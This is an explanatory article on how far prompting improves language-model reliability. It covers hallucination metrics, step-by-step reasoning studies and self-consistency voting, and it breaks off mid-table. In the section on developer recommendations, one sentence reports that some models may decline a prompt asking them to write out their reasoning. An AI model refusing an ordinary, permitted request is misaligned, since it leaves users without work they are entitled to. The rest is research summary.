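# How far prompting can make a language model's answers more reliable, and where it stops

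## What a prompt can change, and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives it, usually a question and any standing instructions placed before the conversation. Guides for users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often recommend instructions to reduce wrong answers. Most of these instructions ask the model to reason step by step, to answer several times, to check its own answer, or to admit when it does not know. Whether such an instruction works depends on what caused the error and how the tester measures reliability.

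### How a prompt acts on a model

In its main training, a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. A large model rarely misspells because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not stored the date can only produce a plausible one.

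Training produces a large set of fixed numbers, the model's parameters. To answer a question, the model uses them to compute how likely each possible next word is, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors, they got three different dates, all wrong. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

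A language model continues the text in its prompt, so changing the prompt changes which continuations are likely, but it does not change the model's parameters. A prompt can also supply facts for the model to use, for instance in a pasted document, but an instruction such as "be accurate" does not add any.

### Three sources of error

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but does not recall it in response to this question, or because it had the information it needed but reasoned incorrectly. These errors look the same to someone who sees only the answer.

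In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. Each model answered every question eight times. They first gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about a hundred words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the parameters. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, using two wordings for each of two directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four questions.

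Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer at once, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of those. Only part of this gap comes from the strict definition, which counts a fact as a failure if the model gives it in one direction but misses it in the other. The gap is widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63% of the encoded facts in the obscure group, compared with 85% in the popular one. Small models can encode far fewer facts, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had encoded only 15%. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor as training text, so the share that a model never learned may well be larger in specialist fields.

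If a model never learned a fact, an instruction cannot supply it and can only change whether the model guesses or declines to answer.

Prompting can help more when a model has encoded a fact but fails to recall it. The encoding test is itself a kind of prompt, and models given the right passage produced facts that they missed when asked directly. That is of little use to someone who would need the article to write the passage. Calderon and colleagues also compared questions close to the article's wording with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. "Thinking" did help. This is their term for intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, either because a prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to do it. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with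 only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. Some of the successes with unencoded facts may be educated guesses.

Reasoning errors look like the most promising target for a prompt, since the model already has the knowledge it needs and goes wrong only in the steps between question and answer. How many of these errors remain depends on the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, while on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Most of their errors on this test were therefore on knowledge questions.

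### What to count

Suppose someone asks a model the same 100 questions under two prompts. With a plain prompt, the model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With a cautious prompt, which invites it to abstain when unsure, it gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
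| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 100% | 60% |
| Error rate among answers given | wrong answers ÷ answers given | 40% | 17% |
| Wrong answers overall | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| "Hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience | wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |

The plain prompt has higher accuracy, but the cautious prompt does much better on every measure of error, with ten fewer right answers and thirty fewer wrong ones. Which is "more reliable" depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the two prompts tie when a wrong answer loses a third of a point. The plain prompt scores higher when the penalty is smaller, and the cautious one when it is larger. A person collecting ideas for a pub quiz and a pharmacist checking a dose could reasonably choose different prompts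 from the same table.

The last two rows matter because published tests use the same words for different fractions. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions and calls the result the error rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model with 98 right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention would have a hallucination rate of 50% by that definition, although almost all its answers were right.

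Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual share of correct answers. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI notes that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Good calibration also does not guarantee that the stated confidence will help a reader find the errors. Under the plain prompt above, a model that attached "60% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader could not tell which forty answers to doubt.

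### Right on average and right every time

A model with 90% accuracy may always answer the same 90% of questions correctly and always miss the rest, or it may have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. A single run through the questions can't distinguish these cases, but asking each question ten times can. The first model would be right all ten times on 90% of the questions, and the second on only about 35%, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35.

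In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, which come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026).

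Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so those numbers don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. The comparison between one try and many is still valid because both use the same questions. The lower figure is more relevant to someone building a prompt into software that will run it thousands of times.

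### The main test sets

Three sets of questions recur in research on prompting.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and mainly tests scientific reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34% even with access to the web. The usual score is plain accuracy, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its general index in September because leading models had saturated it, so a prompt can improve little there unless the model is older or smaller.

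SimpleQA tests recall. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, describe it as a set of short factual questions, each with a single verifiable answer, and object that such questions cannot probe several pieces of deeper knowledge at once. But the format lets graders separate responses cleanly into right, wrong and abstained, so it can show large differences in error between models with similar accuracy. In OpenAI's own figures, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%. Neither is reliable enough to consult on obscure facts without looking them up.

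PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another set of short factual questions. They generated the questions from entries in the Wikidata database, using fixed templates, and recorded how many views each subject's Wikipedia page receives, so researchers can see whether a method helps with famous subjects, obscure ones or both.

### Error rates of the leading models in late 2026

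For current models, the most informative figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test in which the model must answer from its parameters without searching. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A revised version, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

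Artificial Analysis publishes the leading scores on its page for the test, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) adds further results for Google's models and their rivals. Between them they give enough to work out the full split for four models, to within a point or two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or only partly right | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
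| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

The ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by error. Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, but nearly one in four of the answers it gives is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer, and about one in 25 of its answers is wrong. The two models differ in the same way as the plain and cautious prompts. Anyone testing an instruction to abstain therefore has to know how the model behaves without it, because Argon has far fewer wrong answers to remove than Fable.

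Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a version that is slightly harder for most models.

Newer models do not always guess less, though. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates, which are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. The 59% means that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

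## Asking the model to think step by step

"Think step by step" is probably the best-known instruction for getting better answers from a chatbot. It asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A model computes each word from all the text before it, so the steps it writes can change its answer. In 2022 the technique produced very large gains on arithmetic problems. Developers have since trained their leading models to reason this way without being asked. The reasoning still helps those models, but the instruction adds little.

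### Early results on arithmetic

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with worked examples. The prompt for most math problems contained eight questions with worked solutions, followed by the new question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only questions and answers. When the examples included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

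The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Accuracy on problems that took a single step to solve improved very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tried three variations to find out which feature of the worked solutions mattered. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before answering, which helped little on problems whose wording was hard to turn into an equation. In the second, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which added length but no content. In the third, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Scores in the second and third variations were about the same as with no reasoning. In those models, the benefit depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

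A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of math word problems. Prompting with eight worked examples still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%, but someone has to write the examples for each kind of task.

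They tried 16 openings on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning:

| Opening of the model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| No added opening | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The word "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step," presumably because a text that begins that way usually goes on to list steps. Even among openings that encouraged reasoning, the wording could change the score by more than 20 points.

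Results outside arithmetic and puzzles were already mixed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the instruction. Sometimes the model reasoned sensibly and then named several options instead of one. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps, an apparent gain from 12.7% to 54.8% came from a bad baseline. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase they used to extract the answer, the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it.

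### Where the gains are concentrated

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct ones, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain from step-by-step prompts was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with step-by-step prompts and 56.1% without. They did not count that difference as a success, because writing out steps uses more computation and a fair comparison would give the alternative the same amount, for instance to combine the answers to several prompts.

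Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Scores rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but changed little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total improvement came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. For non-math questions, the researchers found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

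To find out why step-by-step prompting helps with math and logic, "To CoT or not to CoT?" separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first wrote its plan as a short computer program or a set of logical formulas. Then either the model stated the result at once, the model worked through the plan in steps, or ordinary software executed the plan. Most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the software usually did that work better than the model. For a long calculation, a chatbot that can run code is therefore a better choice than one told to think step by step. Few everyday questions can be turned into a program, but step-by-step prompting helped little with the rest anyway.

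### The Wharton test

By 2025 many ordinary chatbots wrote out steps without being asked, and developers were also selling reasoning models, which they train to write a chain of thought before answering. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania that is part of a series on prompting.

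They gave eight models the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and asked each question 25 times under each condition. The direct prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking". Another prompt said "Think step by step." The default prompt had neither instruction and also left out their usual rule about answer format. The other step-by-step wordings they tried made a negligible difference.

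Five of the models were not reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 11.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini gained the least of the five, 4.4 points, and that gain could have been due to chance.

When asked to think step by step, Sonnet gained 10.1 points in the share of questions it got right all 25 times. GPT-4o did not change significantly on this measure, and the other three models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, even though its average had improved. Step-by-step requests also took 35–600% longer than direct ones, adding 5 to 15 seconds.

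Asking the three reasoning models to think step by step barely changed their average scores. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The share of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time also fell by 13.1 points. Answers took 20–80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds.

Even the larger gains for the older models overstate what most people would see, because they are measured against a direct prompt that forbids reasoning, which few users do. Without that instruction, many of these models wrote a short chain of thought anyway, so part of the measured benefit is the harm done by telling them not to. Meincke and colleagues warn that demanding a bare answer can lower accuracy. Users can easily do this by accident when they ask for "only the letter" or "just the number".

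### How consistency can fall while the average rises

A model can become more accurate overall even as the number of questions it gets right on every attempt falls. Suppose, for example, that a test has 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones.

| | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer to each easy question | 100% | 98% |
| Chance of a right answer to each hard question | 10% | 30% |
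| Average accuracy | 46% | 57% |
| Questions right all 25 times | 40 | about 24 |

Reasoning triples the success rate on the hard questions, which raises the average by 11 points. This improvement doesn't show in the last row because the model still comes nowhere near answering any hard question correctly 25 times in a row. Reasoning also introduces a 2% chance of error on each easy question. The chance of answering one correctly 25 times in a row is therefore 0.98 to the 25th power, or about 60%, so 16 of the 40 easy questions drop out of the count.

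A long answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake, since it picks every word partly at random. The model can also keep going after it reaches the right result, and Kojima and colleagues noticed in 2022 that theirs sometimes added unnecessary steps and ended up with a wrong one.

The "every time" measure is strict. In the example, an error on one try in fifty means that two-fifths of the easy questions no longer count as answered correctly. A student who asks each question once should still prefer the step-by-step prompt, which gives 11 more right answers per hundred. For a company whose direct prompt already handles routine questions dependably, the 2% error rate may matter more than the gains on hard questions, especially if nobody reads the answers before they go out.

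### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer questions about a single fact, such as the year of an award, even though these questions seem to need no step-by-step work.

The team, from Google Research, the Technion and Tel Aviv University, tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so a difference in scores cannot come from a difference in what it has learned. They took 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are fixed templates filled in with names. The models could not search the web.

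On a single try, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 45.7% and 56.9%. The researchers were more interested in repeated tries, so they drew up to 100 separate answers from the same model to each question and estimated the chance that at least one was right. Reasoning raised this chance for all three models on both tests, and the gap between reasoning on and off often widened as the number of answers grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled the chance. So besides favoring answers that the model was already likely to give, reasoning brought out some that it almost never produced otherwise.

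These figures count only right answers and do not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so accuracy could rise while the number of false statements either fell or rose.

About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA did not require several steps, according to the labels that came with the test. The questions labeled as complex showed no clear sign of benefiting more, though that group was small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the benefit seemed to come from something other than breaking a problem into parts, and Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two mechanisms, extra computation and the recall of related facts.

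### Extra computation

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). If it must answer immediately, it has only that much processing to find the fact it needs. Each token it writes before answering adds another round of processing, and later rounds can use the results of earlier ones, even if the tokens themselves carry no information.

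To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain-of-thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Single-try accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 on SimpleQA, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. This was most of the single-try gain from real reasoning, but over many tries the filler fell short of real reasoning.

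To test whether the model simply works better in the mode it has practiced most, the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once, with reasoning still on. This did worse than the long filler, so length itself mattered. One of their examples asks when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. Its ordinary reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out, yet the model then gave the right year, 2018. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single sentence did not.

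More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots in 2022 and found no such effect, but the models they used had not been specially trained to reason before answering. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such training may teach a model, as a by-product, to use the extra tokens for hidden computation.

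### Recall of related facts

When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found few logical derivations. The models mostly listed candidate answers, described searches they would make, and recalled related facts. Recalling these facts might make the answer easier to find, much as thinking of someone's colleagues can help you remember their name. Gekhman and colleagues call this "factual priming".

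Researchers extracted the facts from each chain-of-thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model as extra text with reasoning switched off. Over many tries, this short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Meaningless text of similar length helped much less, so the facts mattered. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With reasoning off but given the facts about the earlier kings, it also answered Birendra. Given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

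This mechanism can fail because the model produces the facts itself and can get them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using web search, checked the facts in 100 chains-of-thought for each question. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain much of that, since they can lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared correct and faulty chains for the same question, and the faulty ones still ended in wrong answers more often. This makes it more likely that errors in the chain directly influence the answer, but it doesn't prove it, because a run that started badly might go wrong in both the chain and the answer for the same reason. Either way, if a visible chain-of-thought contains a false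 statement, the final answer deserves less trust.

In a simulation, checking each fact in the model's reasoning chains with a web search, and keeping only the chains whose facts all passed, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But anyone who can run these searches could look up the answer directly.

### A setting is different from a wording

Gekhman and colleagues changed a setting rather than asking the models to think harder. A user gets the effect by choosing a reasoning model or a "thinking" mode, or by raising the effort level where a product offers that choice. Typing "Let me think." into a chat window would not repeat the filler experiment, in which the researchers overwrote the model's own reasoning.

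This explains much of the difference between their results and the Wharton report's. Meincke and colleagues asked reasoning models to think step by step, which the models were already doing, and saw little change, while Gekhman and colleagues removed the reasoning and saw accuracy fall. But the two teams used very different questions, so a test that varies both the reasoning setting and the prompt's wording in the same models is more convincing.

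Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared models with reasoning on and off, using questions that included trivia (TriviaQA) and competition mathematics (MATH). They turned reasoning off by forcing the model to leave its thinking section empty. For GPT-5.2, they reported results only with reasoning on.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, plus "think step-by-step" |
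|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | MATH | 71.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | – | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | MATH | – | 90.4% | 91.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the setting raised the trivia score by about 15 points and the wording raised it by about one. On mathematics, the setting raised the score by 55 points, while the wording lowered it by half a point. The setting's advantage may be somewhat inflated, since an empty thinking section is unnatural for a model trained to fill it. A fourth and much smaller model gained only about a point on trivia from reasoning.

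Ma and Hewitt conclude that telling a model to think step by step helps recall but not mathematics. They propose that developers have trained these models to reason well about math and code but not about their own stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it gained 1.2 points on MATH. The effects are also tiny, with an average gain of 0.8 points across four models and two sets of factual questions. Further training on trivia questions, with a reward for right answers, helped GPT-OSS-20B far more on TriviaQA, raising its score from 60.1% to 70.0%, but raised its SimpleQA score only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

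In a study of Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues, built-in reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited pages but only 11.3 for the most-visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reversed the order of the source text and 12 on those that followed it. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason became more consistent when they reasoned, answering the same question correctly a larger share of the time. Most of the older models in the Wharton test became less consistent when a prompt made them reason. The training could explain the difference, but so could the questions, since recalling one fact offers fewer chances for error than working through a long physics problem.

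### Tasks where reasoning makes answers worse

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested language models on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. On three of the tasks, leading models also did much worse with a chain-of-thought. The largest drop was for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o. Because these are two different models, reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The effects on the other three tasks were mixed, so when deliberation hurts people on a task, that is a reason to suspect it will hurt a model too, but not a reliable way to predict it.

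The effect is also uneven in newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 on commonsense questions. Extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading of a remark is wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some that depend on the scope of a word. On these, the model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning changed it to a wrong one.

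Long reasoning can itself lower accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary ones for a marginal gain. But a model also tends to write more when it is already having difficulty, so the length may not be what causes the errors. Two experiments address this by controlling the length. In the filler test, accuracy fell although the questions stayed the same. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Long reasoning was associated with failure there too, and capping its length reduced the damage.

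In the same experiments, models answering multiple-choice questions often worked backwards from the options, trying to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion first and then match it to an option.

### What developers now recommend

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3, o4-mini and related models, advises against chain-of-thought prompts such as "think step by step", which it says are unnecessary for these models and can sometimes hinder them. OpenAI now lists that page under older products, but it gives similar advice for the newer GPT-5.5. It recommends describing the desired result and the criteria for success, and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact steps matter.

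Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback when thinking is off. Thinking is always on in several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the fallback doesn't apply to them. Some models may even decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. Anthropic says a general phrase such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a detailed plan written by the user, but it gives no figures. The gains that Ma and Hewitt measured suggest that any benefit would be modest.

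An "effort" setting is the main control over how much these models think, but a prompt can still influence some of them. For developers who find that a model thinks too often, Anthropic supplies a sample instruction telling it to think only when that will meaningfully improve the answer. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort instead. In Anthropic's tests, telling that model to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

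## Asking several times and taking the most common answer

Because a model picks each word partly at random, it may reach the right answer on one try and make a mistake on the next. In a method called self-consistency, a person or program asks the model the same question several times, collects the responses, called samples, and keeps the most common final answer. This can remove errors that vary between samples, but not an error the model makes every time.

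### How the method works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples. A program sends the same prompt many times, with enough randomness that the chains of thought differ. It then extracts the final answer from each chain, ignores the reasoning, and picks the most common answer.

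One example from Wang and colleagues describes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next word, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two samples reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues reasoned that different correct lines of thought are more likely than mistaken ones to lead to the same answer.

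On the math problems of GSM8K, taking the most common of 40 sampled answers raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with a single chain of thought to 74.4%. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gained the same 17.9 points, from 60.1% to 78.0%. Gains were smaller on questions about everyday knowledge, where PaLM-540B improved by 6.3 points on StrategyQA and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

Other ways of using many answers did no better than a plain vote. Picking the one sample that the model rated most probable helped much less. Weighting each vote by its probability gave PaLM-540B 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as without weighting. With another Google model, LaMDA-137B, the researchers shuffled the worked examples 40 times, took the most likely answer to each version and voted on those. This raised accuracy from 17.1% to only 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for self-consistency, so most of the benefit came from varying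 the reasoning.

The method needs final answers that a program can match, such as a number, an option letter or a short name. Two essays will almost never be identical, so a program can't count votes for them without some way to judge whether they agree.

### When a majority beats a single answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample independently has a chance *p* of being right. With an odd number *n* of samples, the chance that the majority is right is

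P(majority right) = Σ (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of right samples, and "n choose k" is the number of ways to choose which samples are right. With five samples and *p* = 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote has a 0.84 chance of being right. With *p* = 0.4, that chance is 0.32, which is worse than a single answer.

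| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.154 |
| Half the questions at 0.9, half at 0.4 | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.577 |

Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to win, whether or not it is right. In the last row, five samples raise accuracy only from 0.650 to 0.654, because gains on the easy questions barely outweigh losses on the hard ones. With 25 samples, accuracy on the easy questions has almost no room left to rise, and the losses outweigh the gains. This also happens with real models. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of samples, because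 the test mixed easy and hard questions.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. The percentages of questions that got worse overstate the practical harm, because they count a fall from 2% to zero the same as one from 45% to zero.

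Bahuguna tested a rule for deciding which questions need a large vote. It accepted the most common of eight answers if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64 answers. For Qwen, the rule used about 37% fewer samples than always taking 64, and accuracy was practically the same, at 36.8%. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

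The formula also assumes that errors are independent across samples. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, taking more samples won't correct it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use this distinction to explain why voting helps with reasoning slips, which tend to differ between samples, but can't supply a fact the model lacks.

### How often wrong answers coincide

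When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if the wrong votes are scattered. Suppose two of eight samples are right. If the six wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins with two votes. If four of the six are the same, the right answer loses four to two, even though the model is just as accurate.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n_a* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

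C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Six different wrong answers give an index of 0, and six identical ones give 1. Four identical answers and two others give 12/30, or 0.4.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering changes this index by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba, with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching the mode leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The study drew eight samples per question on five tests, and collected 74,944 samples in total, including those from four other models used for comparison.

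| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
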